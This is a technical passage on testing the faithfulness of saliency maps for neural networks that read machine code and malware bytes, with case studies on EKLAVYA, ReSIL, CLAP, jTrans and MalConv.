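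The order of randomisation matters because a cascade from the output downwards leaves the lower layers trained until the end. If those layers filter out part of the input, that part can't affect the layers above, and a faithful map will give it a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights, and Binder and colleagues proved a formula for this. When one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, and its total contribution to a unit is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer bypassed by such a connection, the network's output scores stayed strongly correlated with the original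 ones, so a faithful map would not be expected to change much.

They accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, but they would use the test only to pass or fail a method, not to rank the methods that pass. An experiment in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) suggests why. After the researchers randomised a network's last layer, the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.30 for both gradients and integrated gradients, but 0.49 for leaving out one feature at a time. The correlation was probably higher because the network still depended on many of the same inputs after its last layer changed. It is weak evidence that the method ignores the weights, since leaving out a feature measures the network's response directly.

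The explanation method can also add structure of its own. LIME and KernelSHAP divide a picture into regions, hide random sets of them and give each region one score. In May 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reported that after full randomisation their maps kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 with the originals on two of three image networks, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. The rank correlations were much lower, between 0.08 and 0.26. The region boundaries come from the image, so both maps have the same edges even when the scores inside them differ. On the third network, ResNet-50, the randomised output no longer depended on the regions. The maps were constant, and the researchers recorded their similarity as 0, which looks like a pass in a table. ("Full" randomisation also left some parts trained, including the normalisation layers.)

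Code has comparable sources of false similarity. If a method gives each basic block one score, all instructions in a block tie in both maps, so the correlation should be over blocks. If a network splits instructions into parts and the parts' scores are added up, instructions with more parts tend to get larger totals, whether or not the network is trained. Scores should then be correlated only among instructions with the same number of parts. EKLAVYA doesn't have the length problem because it reads each instruction as one vector.

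Position affects EKLAVYA more. In an untrained recurrent network the gates are near one half, so an instruction's direct share of the summary roughly halves with every later instruction. After 20 later instructions, it is about a millionth, so the untrained network's map will mostly rank instructions by how close they are to the end. If the trained network relies on argument reads near the start, its map could even correlate negatively with the untrained one. Researchers should therefore also report how strongly each map correlates with position alone.

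Correlations are noisier for short functions. The correlation between two random rankings of n instructions has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six instructions and 0.045 for 500, so results should be averaged over many functions of similar length. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also recommends several randomisation runs, in case two maps are alike by chance. An upper reference point would also be useful, such as the correlation between maps from two copies of the network trained from different starting weights.

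The same review describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. It isn't sufficient because scores drawn at random for each network would also differ, without explaining either network. It is necessary only where randomising the weights has changed which inputs the network depends on. Occluding a few instructions in both the original and the randomised network is a quick way to check for that change.

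### Deletion and insertion curves

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the weights, but it may still rank the instructions wrongly. A deletion test removes the instructions from highest score to lowest and records the network's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-scoring instructions first, so a correct ranking should give a large area.

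Take again the six-instruction function that computes (a × b + c) × 10, and suppose a network gives "three arguments" a probability of 0.9. Removing `add %rdx,%rax` lowers this by 0.4, removing `imul %rsi,%rax` by 0.2 and removing `mov %rdi,%rax` by 0.1. The other three instructions have no effect, and the effects simply add up. (All these numbers are invented.) The columns show the probability after each number of removals:

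| Order of removal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Top to bottom | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Random, average | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.550 |

The area is the average height of the curve, with the two end values counting half. The correct ranking clearly beats a random order, but so does removing instructions from top to bottom, which uses no information about the network. A fairer comparison replaces each ranked instruction with a random one from the same part of the function. If the network reads bytes or parts of instructions, the random instruction also has to be the same length.

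In this example, the insertion test adds no information, because its area is always 1.1 minus the deletion area. The two tests differ when evidence is redundant. If either of two reads of rdx is enough for the prediction, deletion has no effect until both are removed, while inserting either one restores the prediction.

Saliency maps sometimes score worse than a random order. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) included a random order in its comparison of methods on an image network. On selectivity, a deletion score for which lower is better, the random order got 3.57, integrated gradients 4.84 and occlusion 5.21. On pixel flipping, another deletion score, integrated gradients did better than the random order and occlusion did worse. Without the random order, the comparison would have shown only that integrated gradients did better than occlusion on both scores.

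### Removal without unnatural inputs

Unfamiliar inputs distort deletion curves as they do occlusion scores, and the problem gets worse as more instructions disappear.

For images, researchers have tried less disruptive replacements. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the detail. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses another network to fill the gap with plausible content. Blur has no useful equivalent in code, because the average of several instruction vectors is not an instruction. The mask markers and sampled instructions used for occlusion can replace it.

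Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) instead trains a new network on the damaged inputs, so the network is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test. The paper removes the highest-scoring share of features from every input, trains a new network and measures its accuracy, with five training runs for each saliency method and each share. If accuracy falls, the removed features carried information that the remaining ones can't replace. If accuracy holds, the removed features may have been unimportant, or the remaining ones may duplicate them. When features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

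Unoptimised machine code contains many such duplicates because functions also keep their arguments on the stack, so removing the register reads leaves the stack reads in place.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested saliency methods by removing the pixels each one chose from a set of small photographs and then retraining. With integrated gradients or Guided Backprop, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. It dropped much earlier with Grad-CAM and three other methods. Two of these, which produce smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps nearly closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in this test and in ROAD, a later variant meant to avoid unnatural inputs. The equivalent in code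 would be a bias towards maps that mark unbroken runs of instructions. One can check for this by averaging each map over neighbouring instructions and seeing whether its score improves.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the accuracies come from new networks, so they indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Someone who wants to know why one existing network miscounts arguments needs a test on that network.

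In code, the masks can reveal the answer. If a map marks exactly the instructions that read arguments, and a script masks them all, the retrained network can count the masks. Masking a fixed share of every function prevents this, but the positions of the masks may still be informative. A control network given only those positions, with all other instructions hidden, would show how much they reveal.

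### A case study on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study from September 2026, measured how much the choice of replacement affects the result. They trained a vision Transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. They painted it black, painted it white, filled it with the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking, which stops the network from attending to the patch at all. These are some of the areas (lower is better):

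| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans, so the network's confidence probably collapsed regardless of which patches were removed first. An evaluator who tried only black patches would have concluded that none of these maps was much use.

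Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the two best methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two methods are never more than 0.010 apart and their confidence intervals overlap. The change in the distance from random is far larger.

They also warn about maps that don't explain a particular class. Raw attention weights are the same for every diagnosis, while Grad-CAM explains one diagnosis at a time. For a fair comparison, they averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area under attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, so much of its advantage had come from information about the class. EKLAVYA's summed derivatives also don't explain a particular count. If they do worse in a deletion test than integrated gradients for the predicted count, the summing may be the reason.

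Attention masking suits Transformers, which now dominate binary analysis. The equivalent in a recurrent network is to skip the update for the removed instruction. This amounts to deleting the instruction, so it has the same drawbacks as deletion in occlusion.

### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a map has passed these tests and gives `add %rdx,%rax` a large positive score for "three arguments". Strengthening this input still might not raise the output further, and an instruction with a score of zero might still matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from a large class of methods can't reliably rule out either possibility.

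The theorem covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear here means that when the network's output is a sum of functions of single features, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

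The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, as an all-zero embedding normally does. The second is that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

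A single feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let its value be 1 and its baseline 0, and consider three functions:

- f(x) = x, which rises at 1
- f(x) = min(2x, 1), which is flat to the right of 1 and just to its left
- f(x) = min(2x, 2 − x), which falls at 1

Each function is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 in every case. That score doesn't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. A feature can also score 0 when the output responds to it. The function max(x, 1 − x) equals f(x) = x near 1, but it is also 1 at the baseline, so its score is 0. By linearity, the same construction works on one of several features while the others have no effect.

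Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a rule that uses only the scores to choose between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the probability of recognising one kind and its specificity the probability of recognising the other, each for the least favourable network. For any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

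Training may never produce the least favourable network, and two tests partly address this concern. The first used a family of simple polynomials, for which the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The second used ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. It moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real change in output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and one pixel rarely matters much, so their results may be too pessimistic for whole instructions.

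The theorem leaves several things standing. Completeness still gives a correct account of the difference between an input and a baseline, if that is what someone wants to know. The gradient correctly identifies whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. And anyone can run the network on changed inputs and look. For a network whose output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

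1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that isn't there. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 trials detect the effect about 90% of the time. The number grows quickly when several features can change together. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs.

Direct trials are easier with code, because instructions are discrete. Replacing each of 30 instructions with each of 100 common alternatives takes 3,000 runs and shows the exact effect of each replacement. Testing every pair of instructions the same way would take 4.35 million runs, so a saliency map is still useful for choosing which pairs to try.

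*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable when the network is retrained, and complete if the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. A complete ranking places every feature above or below every other. Matching `push` and `pop` instructions are a likely case of collinear features in machine code. If one trained copy relies on the `push` and an equally accurate copy relies on the `pop`, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one copy or leave the pair unranked. Anyone who claims that one of two such instructions matters more therefore has to specify which trained copy they are describing.

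## What saliency scores showed on disassembled functions

Chua and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what EKLAVYA relies on in a function. For each question about the network, they read the maps of 20 functions whose signatures it had predicted correctly. They concluded that it identifies the registers that carry arguments, registers that a function uses before writing to them, and the set-up of the stack frame, the function's workspace on the stack. An expert would find all three sensible. Even the stack frame set-up can help with counting arguments, because unoptimised functions usually copy their arguments onto the stack right after it.

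Choosing only correct predictions leaves out the most interesting comparison, which is with incorrect ones. If the network succeeds because it finds argument registers, those registers should get lower scores when it fails. The sample is also small. If one correct prediction in ten depended on something other than these registers, 20 randomly chosen maps would miss every such case 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

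Reading the maps by hand is also difficult because the three conclusions together cover most of what happens at the start of an unoptimised function. A high score on `push %rbp` can be read as frame set-up, and one on `mov %rdi,-8(%rbp)` as use of an argument register, so few scores there could have counted against the network. A stricter reading would have fixed the categories first, counted the maps that didn't fit, and compared the maps with those from an untrained copy of the network.

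### Sorting the top-scoring instructions

Lin and colleagues took the first two of these steps. For each test sample, they found the instruction with the highest saliency score in their retrained EKLAVYA, then sorted these instructions into six categories. A sample is either a function's own body (a callee) or the code before a call (a caller). In the table, a "true" argument register is one that carries an argument of the function in question. The examples assume a function with three integer arguments, whose true registers are rdi, rsi and rdx. The counts are for clang.

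| Top-scoring instruction | Example | Callers, O0 | Callers, O1 | Callees, O0 | Callees, O1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a true argument register | `mov $5,%rdx` | 966 | 724 | 74 | 58 |
| Writes another argument register | `mov $10,%rcx` | 469 | 588 | 100 | 150 |
| Reads a true argument register | `add %rdx,%rax` | 21 | 37 | 965 | 706 |
| Reads another argument register | `imul %rcx,%rax` | 136 | 81 | 90 | 317 |
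| Otherwise uses rsp or rbp | `sub $0x20,%rsp` | 172 | 138 | 228 | 70 |
| None of these | `ret` | 1,341 | 1,569 | 323 | 678 |
| Accuracy on argument counts | | 93.87% | 87.41% | 98.91% | 84.83% |

The analysis left out functions without arguments because no instruction could be the right answer for them. A caller has to write its arguments into the registers and a callee has to read them, so the first row shows the expected answer for callers and the third row shows it for callees.

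In unoptimised (O0) callers, only 966 of the 3,105 instructions with the top saliency scores (31%) write a true argument register, while 1,341 (43%) touch neither an argument register nor the stack. Yet the network counts the arguments correctly in almost 94% of cases. In callees, the share of top instructions that read a true argument register falls from 54% at O0 to 36% at O1, and the share that touch neither an argument register nor the stack rises from 18% to 34%. Lin and colleagues conclude from these counts that EKLAVYA relies on the wrong instructions.

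Whether 31% is low depends on what an untrained network would get. An untrained recurrent network tends to give its highest scores to the last instructions it reads, so random picking is the wrong baseline. It would rarely find the instructions that access true argument registers, which make up a very small part of the input. In a caller sample, the last instructions are those just before the call, where compilers put the arguments into registers, so an untrained copy of EKLAVYA might do quite well on callers. In callees, the argument reads cluster near the start, where an untrained copy would give low scores, so the 54% is probably better evidence of learning than the 31%.

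The counts also don't follow accuracy very closely. With gcc, the share of callers whose top instruction writes a true argument register rises from 17% at O0 to 24% at O1, while accuracy falls from 97.41% to 90.56%.

A second set of counts covers only the wrong predictions, so we can calculate the network's error rate for each kind of top instruction. For clang callers at O0, the network was wrong in 61 of the 966 cases (6.3%) where the top instruction wrote a true argument register, and in 50 of the 1,341 cases (3.7%) where it was in the last category. The network therefore made errors more often when an expert would find its saliency map more convincing. The results for clang callees at O1 are closer to what one would hope. The error rate was about 11% when the top instruction read a true argument register, 14% when it was in the last category and 30% when it read one of the other argument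 registers. For callees, a high score on the wrong argument register is therefore a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong.

One reason for the odd result on callers may be that the last category contains legitimate evidence, such as `call` instructions. An expert counting the arguments of one call has to find where the previous call ended, because earlier register writes may belong to that one. Floating-point arguments, which use other registers, also fall into the last category. Conversely, the third row includes reads of rdi even if the function has already overwritten rdi with a value of its own. The categories therefore test whether the network attends to argument registers, but they don't test Chua and colleagues' claim about use before write.

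### Evidence that the compiler removed

Lin and colleagues, who attributed most of the errors to missing evidence, counted four situations in which the instructions don't match the label, or in which an argument register has a second use:

| Situation | O0 | O1 |
|---|---|---|
| The function passes an argument on, and only a helper function reads it | 0 | 1,182 |
| The function never uses the argument | 0 | 1,189 |
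| A wrapper function makes a call with the argument registers as it received them | 0 | 819 |
| The code uses an argument register for a temporary value | 6,803 | 3,218 |

`lua_toboolean` is an example of the first situation. It passes all its arguments to the helper `index2adr`, and its own body contains no instruction that reads them. The third situation affects callers. For example, `ar_emul_append` makes a call with five arguments, but the four instructions before the call access no argument register because the values are already in place.

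Such samples can also affect predictions for other functions. During training, the network receives a body without argument reads together with a label such as "three". Training can reduce the error only by adjusting the weights to whatever else in the body goes with that label, such as a typical length or a common sequence of calls. Another function with a nearly identical body may have a different label. The network very likely learns some irrelevant cues this way, and it may then use them even on functions that do contain argument reads.

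`bfd_arch_default_fill` has three arguments but uses only the first. Its highest saliency score falls on a call instruction, and no reader of the code could do much better. `getcon` has one argument and an instruction that reads it, but the highest score falls on the next instruction and the prediction is wrong. In one caller that passes five arguments, the instruction that writes the fifth argument register has a very low score, and the network predicts three arguments.

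Sometimes the right instruction had the highest saliency score and the prediction was still wrong. Those instructions tended to be farther from the start of the function, or from the call, than in correctly predicted samples. This could mean that the network loses information over long distances, as recurrent networks often do. In 136 of the 168 wrong predictions for unoptimised clang callers, at least one of the five highest-scoring instructions wrote to a true argument register, so most of these errors can't be explained by the network missing every argument. A network may detect the first two arguments and miss the third.

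### ReSIL

Lin, Gao and Lo (2022), in *ReSIL*, had already traced many of the network's errors to missing evidence by examining the instructions in functions it got wrong. The later saliency counts agree with that diagnosis, but the researchers didn't need them to reach it. Their repair, also called ReSIL, keeps EKLAVYA's network and changes its data:

1. **Put the evidence back.** A program analysis finds argument reads in helper functions and argument writes in the callers of wrappers. ReSIL inserts a summary of each one into the function under study. The summaries keep the original operands but have opcodes that Intel's manual does not define, so the network can learn to treat them differently from ordinary instructions.
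2. **Change the labels for unused arguments.** The label becomes the number of arguments that a function uses. `jpeg_free_large`, for example, gets the label "two" instead of "three".
3. **Remove irrelevant instructions.** Only branches and instructions that access argument registers or stack addresses remain.
4. **Output five answers.** Some cases are undecidable from the code, so ReSIL lists its five most likely counts.

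For clang callees at O1, accuracy rose from 84.83% with EKLAVYA to 92.68% with the version of ReSIL that gives five answers. ReSIL's single most likely answer was correct in 90.67% of cases. The new labels also apply to the test functions, so the two systems were tested on slightly different tasks, which probably accounts for a large part of the gain. Over repeated runs, EKLAVYA consistently miscounted about 130 O1 functions with unused arguments in each test fold (one fifth of the data), while ReSIL miscounted about 20. The total improvement on O1 callees, for both compilers together, was about 190 functions per fold. The change of task may be harmless for control-flow integrity, since existing defences already let a caller supply more arguments than a callee uses, but it is a problem for someone who wants to recover the declared signature.

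ReSIL's saliency maps look much more like an expert's. For most callers and callees, the top instruction accesses a true argument register. Part of this improvement must be automatic, because ReSIL deletes most of the instructions in the last category, so they can't rank first. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a version that only deletes the irrelevant instructions. In most callees, its top instruction read one of the other argument registers, which is hardly an improvement. ReSIL's better results evidently came from the inserted summaries and corrected labels.

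The inserted summaries also gave the network something new to rely on. In a function called `stringer`, the only instruction that reads an argument comes after a call. EKLAVYA correctly predicted one argument, but ReSIL predicted none, which Lin and colleagues attributed to the lack of an inserted summary before the call. They found fewer than ten cases that EKLAVYA got right and ReSIL got wrong, so this does little harm to accuracy, but an expert would not ignore a visible read because a summary was missing.

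### Is the network or the map at fault?

A high score on an irrelevant instruction can mean that the network relies on it or that the saliency formula scored it wrongly. Lin and colleagues took the first view. But their formula, like EKLAVYA's, sums over all outputs. An instruction that reads an argument should raise the output for one argument count and lower it for another, and these opposite effects cancel in the sum.

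ReSIL's maps somewhat support the formula, because the same calculation, on a network of the same design, ranked argument registers first once the data made them more informative. The error rates for callers are evidence against a simple reading of the maps. If a top score in the last category meant that the network had missed the arguments, the network should have failed more often in those cases, but it failed less often.

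Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- **Replace the instructions in question.** For callers whose top instruction is in the last category, replace that instruction with another from the same category, and separately replace the writes to true argument registers. If the prediction depends mainly on the register writes, the map is wrong. If it depends on the top instruction, the map is right and the network may be using a shortcut.
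- **Train on data with a known answer.** Take real functions and swap every instruction in the last category for a random one, so that these instructions carry no information about the label. If a new network still reaches high accuracy, it must be using the remaining instructions (or the length of the function). A map that keeps giving the random fillers top scores would then be at fault.
- **Score one class at a time.** Recompute the maps for the predicted count minus the runner-up. If argument registers move to the top, the earlier result came from summing over classes.

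The first experiment also needs to cover groups of instructions, because unoptimised code duplicates evidence on the stack.

### Masking instructions in CLAP and jTrans

*Which Instructions Matter the Most* (Dannehl, Valenzuela and Kinder, 2025) later measured directly how hiding instructions affects two Transformers, jTrans and CLAP. Both turn a whole function into one vector, so that functions compiled from the same source code get similar vectors. jTrans learns partly by predicting where jump instructions lead, while CLAP learns to match functions with written explanations of their source code. Both also train by filling in hidden parts of the code, so their training inputs already include mask markers.

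The researchers masked one instruction at a time and calculated the cosine similarity between the function's original vector and its new one. A low similarity means that the instruction had a large effect. They illustrated this with a function that releases a block of memory and sets the stored pointer to zero (in their notation the destination comes first):

| Instruction | Tokens | Similarity after masking | Rank | Quantile |
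|---|---|---|---|---|
| `endbr64` | 1 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.83 |
| `sub rsp, 8` | 3 | 0.998 | 5 | 0.67 |
| `mov rdi, cs:qword_243E0` | 8 | 0.965 | 3 | 0.33 |
| `call cs:free_ptr` | 6 | 0.498 | 1 | 0.00 |
| `mov cs:qword_243E0, 0` | 8 | 0.932 | 2 | 0.17 |
| `add rsp, 8` | 3 | 0.998 | 7 | 1.00 |
| `retn` | 1 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.50 |

Masking the call to `free` changes the vector far more than masking any other instruction. The two instructions that handle the pointer have the next largest effect, and the stack adjustments hardly matter. This ranking agrees well with how a programmer would summarise the function.

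The raw similarities can't be compared across functions, because one instruction in a function of 300 has less effect than one in a function of seven. Dannehl and colleagues therefore converted each instruction's rank into a quantile, (rank − 1) / (n − 1) for a function with n instructions, where 0 is the most important. Masking eight tokens (the pieces into which the networks split each instruction) also hides more of the function than masking one, so they compared each type of instruction only with others of the same token length. They expressed the difference from the average quantile in standard deviations, with negative values for types of instruction that were more important than average.

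The untrained controls show why the second correction was necessary. With random weights, an instruction's importance depended strongly on its number of tokens and varied less among instructions of equal length. Ranking instructions by raw similarity could therefore have made long instructions look important in a network that had learned nothing. Two-token calls and jumps were both at least 0.9 standard deviations more important than average in trained CLAP, but 0.2 less important in untrained CLAP. Calls also gained importance with training in jTrans, going from 0.3 standard deviations less important than average to 0.4 more important.

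Training also improved function matching. Recall@1, the share of searches in which the top result comes from the same source code as the query, was 0.76 for trained CLAP and 0.18 for the untrained copy. For jTrans, it was 0.55 with training and 0.24 without. The untrained networks still did far better than random guessing, as did the sentiment probes on the random BERT.

For any network that outputs a vector, saliency scores measure how far the vector moves when an instruction is masked, but not whether the move changes the result of a search. Masking an instruction could shift the vector a long way and leave the nearest match the same. Repeating the search with the masked function would show whether the match changes in each case.

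The designers of jTrans added a training task and a special encoding for jumps, yet jumps were only slightly more important than average (−0.1), and no more important than in the untrained copy (−0.2). Dannehl and colleagues asked whether the jump-related design contributes much to performance. *On the Effectiveness of Custom Transformers for Binary Analysis*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, gives an independent reason for doubt. It compared jTrans and three other customised Transformers with a plain BERT on four tasks, and BERT did about as well or better on all of them.

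### Calls and the names in them

In CLAP, the importance of a call depended largely on whether it included a function's name. Before CLAP receives a function, the disassembler IDA Pro replaces the addresses of known library functions with their names, as in `call cs:free_ptr`. Dannehl and colleagues compared calls with and without names. Unnamed calls, most of which go to other functions in the same program, were about as important as the average instruction, while named calls were much more important.

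A human analyst would also look at the names first, so this is sensible behaviour. But CLAP relies on text that the disassembler supplies, so it is too generous to say that it has learned that calls matter. If a program contains its own copy of the library, with the symbol names stripped, the disassembler may show only an address. Small spelling differences also remain in the input. The library function `memcpy` appears in the data twice as `call memcpy`, 651 times with a leading underscore and 4,625 times as `cs:memcpy_ptr`. Very long C++ names had little effect, probably because the network splits them into meaningless pieces.

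jTrans receives no such names, because its preparation step replaces them with "xxx". Dannehl and colleagues suggested that this contributes to its lower accuracy. The two networks also differ in their training, so a fair test would be to train CLAP without names.

In a follow-up, *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (April 2026), Valenzuela and Kinder gave both networks more information about unnamed calls. They combined each function's vector with those of the functions it calls, using a second network trained to match functions from the same source. As a check, they also gave every function a random vector and confirmed that training then didn't significantly improve the results. In a pool of 1,000 function pairs, the best version raised Recall@1 from 0.758 to 0.867 for CLAP and from 0.579 to 0.817 for jTrans. The larger gain for jTrans fits the idea that it had lacked information about what a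 function calls.

The improvement did not carry over to other tasks. When Valenzuela and Kinder used the new vectors to predict words in function names, every version did worse than the original CLAP and jTrans. The second network's training also reduced accuracy at identifying the compiler's optimisation level. A saliency result for an embedding applies to the task it was trained for, so although calls are important for matching functions from the same source, a vector with more information about them doesn't necessarily represent the function better for every purpose.

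### A shortcut that does nothing

The first instruction in the seven-line example, `endbr64`, marks a place where an indirect jump or call may land. It supports control-flow integrity and otherwise does nothing. Compilers emit it only under certain settings, so its presence depends on how a program was built rather than on what a function does.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Binary Code Similarity Transformer Models by Semantics-Driven Instruction Deemphasis*, found that jTrans depended on the instruction `endbr64`. They compiled one function, `xrealloc`, with GCC at O3 and with clang at O0. Only the GCC version began with `endbr64`, and jTrans gave the pair a similarity of 0.3, although most pairs from the same source should score above 0.5. Adding `endbr64` to the clang version by hand raised the similarity to 0.60, and removing it from the GCC version instead raised the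 similarity to 0.52, though neither edit changes what the function computes.

The cause was in the training pairs. A sample with the same proportions as jTrans's training data had one similar pair for every two dissimilar ones. Among pairs in which only one function contained `endbr64`, about 18,000 were similar and 493,000 were dissimilar, a ratio of 1 to 27. A mismatch in this instruction therefore predicted "dissimilar" very well, and the network learned it.

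Xu and colleagues used saliency to search for other instructions of this kind. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove each instruction from 200 sampled training functions in turn, and record how much the function's vector changes. In the `xrealloc` example, removing `endbr64` changed the cosine by 0.1 and removing the call to `realloc` by only 0.05.
2. For the instructions with unusually large effects, use program analysis to check whether they contribute to any value that should survive recompilation, such as a return value, an argument passed to another function or data in global memory.
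3. Delete the instructions that affect the vector but not these values from all functions, and fine-tune the network again.

For jTrans, this meant removing `endbr64` and a few similar instructions, including `or [rsp], 0`, which GCC inserts and which leaves the stored value unchanged. On programs from compilers newer than those in the training data, the share of correct first matches rose from 37.2% to 51.6%, and results improved on all seven test programs. Across six combinations of network and training data, the gains ranged from 3.7 to 14.4 percentage points. On programs from familiar compilers, the gains averaged only about three points, as one would expect if the deleted instructions had been shortcuts that work mainly on data resembling the training set.

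Dannehl and colleagues later confirmed the role of `endbr64` by masking it, whereas Xu and colleagues had removed it. Its importance was 0.5 standard deviations above average in trained jTrans and 0.2 below average in the untrained copy. The agreement matters because removal and masking distort a function in different ways. CLAP did not share the problem. It represents `endbr64` as one token, and training reduced that token's importance from 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations below average.

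In 629 cases, CLAP received `endbr64` as 20 tokens, and these instances, unusually, had extremely high saliency scores. The instruction takes no operands, but IDA Pro had attached a comment with an alternative name for the function, and preprocessing had left that comment in the network's input. If the researchers had not separated instructions by token length, averaging might easily have hidden this leak.

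Xu and colleagues also used another Transformer, Trex, to test which parts of their method the improvement required. When they skipped the program analysis and deleted whatever had the largest effect on the vectors, they kept some of the gain but also lost instructions that carry meaning. When they skipped the saliency step and deleted instructions based on program analysis alone, the gain almost disappeared, because most of those instructions had hardly influenced the network.

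## What networks that read raw bytes were found to use

EKLAVYA, CLAP and jTrans receive code that a disassembler has divided into instructions. Many malware detectors skip that step and read a program file as one long sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. This avoids disassembly errors, but it makes saliency maps harder to check, because each score applies to a single byte and few people can judge whether the byte at a given offset should matter.

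A byte's meaning depends on where it appears. The byte 55 (in hexadecimal) is the instruction `push %ebp` in 32-bit code, the letter U in text, and part of a number or a compressed picture elsewhere. Within code, x86 instructions vary in length, so a byte's meaning also depends on the bytes before it. In `83 ec 4c`, which subtracts a constant from the stack pointer, 4c is the constant, but at the start of an instruction it would mean something else. If a saliency map highlights only the 4c, a reader has to disassemble the surrounding code to judge the highlight.

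What a byte means also depends on its position in the file. Windows programs follow the Portable Executable (PE) format, which begins with a DOS header left over from the 1980s. Windows now uses only that header's first two bytes and its pointer to the COFF header and optional header, which hold what Windows needs to load the program. The program's sections come next, with the compiled code usually in one called .text, and unused slack bytes fill the gaps between sections. Four zero bytes are a missing checksum if they are in the optional header's checksum field but filler if they are in a gap, so someone has to parse the file to find out which one a network responded to.

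### MalConv and the file header

MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a widely studied detector of this type. It turns each byte into an eight-number embedding and slides filters along the file. A filter is a small set of weights that responds strongly to a particular pattern of neighbouring values. MalConv has one layer of filters and keeps only each filter's strongest response across the whole file.

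Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a file. As the baseline, they used an empty file, which consists entirely of a special padding symbol and produced no response. They rejected a file of zero bytes because MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

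Demetrio and colleagues then added up the attributions within each part of the file. The COFF and optional headers had larger totals than the sections, although .text also had a large share. In a malware example, some bytes of the DOS header counted towards malware and others against it, even though Windows ignores these bytes and they are the same in nearly every program. They concluded that MalConv had learned a spurious correlation between the form of the headers and the labels.

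### From activations back to file structures

In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) worked out what the highlighted bytes were as well as where they were. Their network reads the first 100 KB of a file and represents each byte as ten numbers, called an embedding. It then applies five layers of filters, condensing the results between layers so that later layers combine patterns over longer stretches of the file. They trained three versions and tested them on 16.55 million files from the summer of 2018, all newer than the training files. One version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend on just a few of them.

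| Version | Training files | Share of malware | Outlying byte values | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | 13 | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | 20% | 31 | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | 20% | 158 | 0.869 | 0.87 |

(F1 combines the share of malware that the network found with the share of its alarms that were right.)

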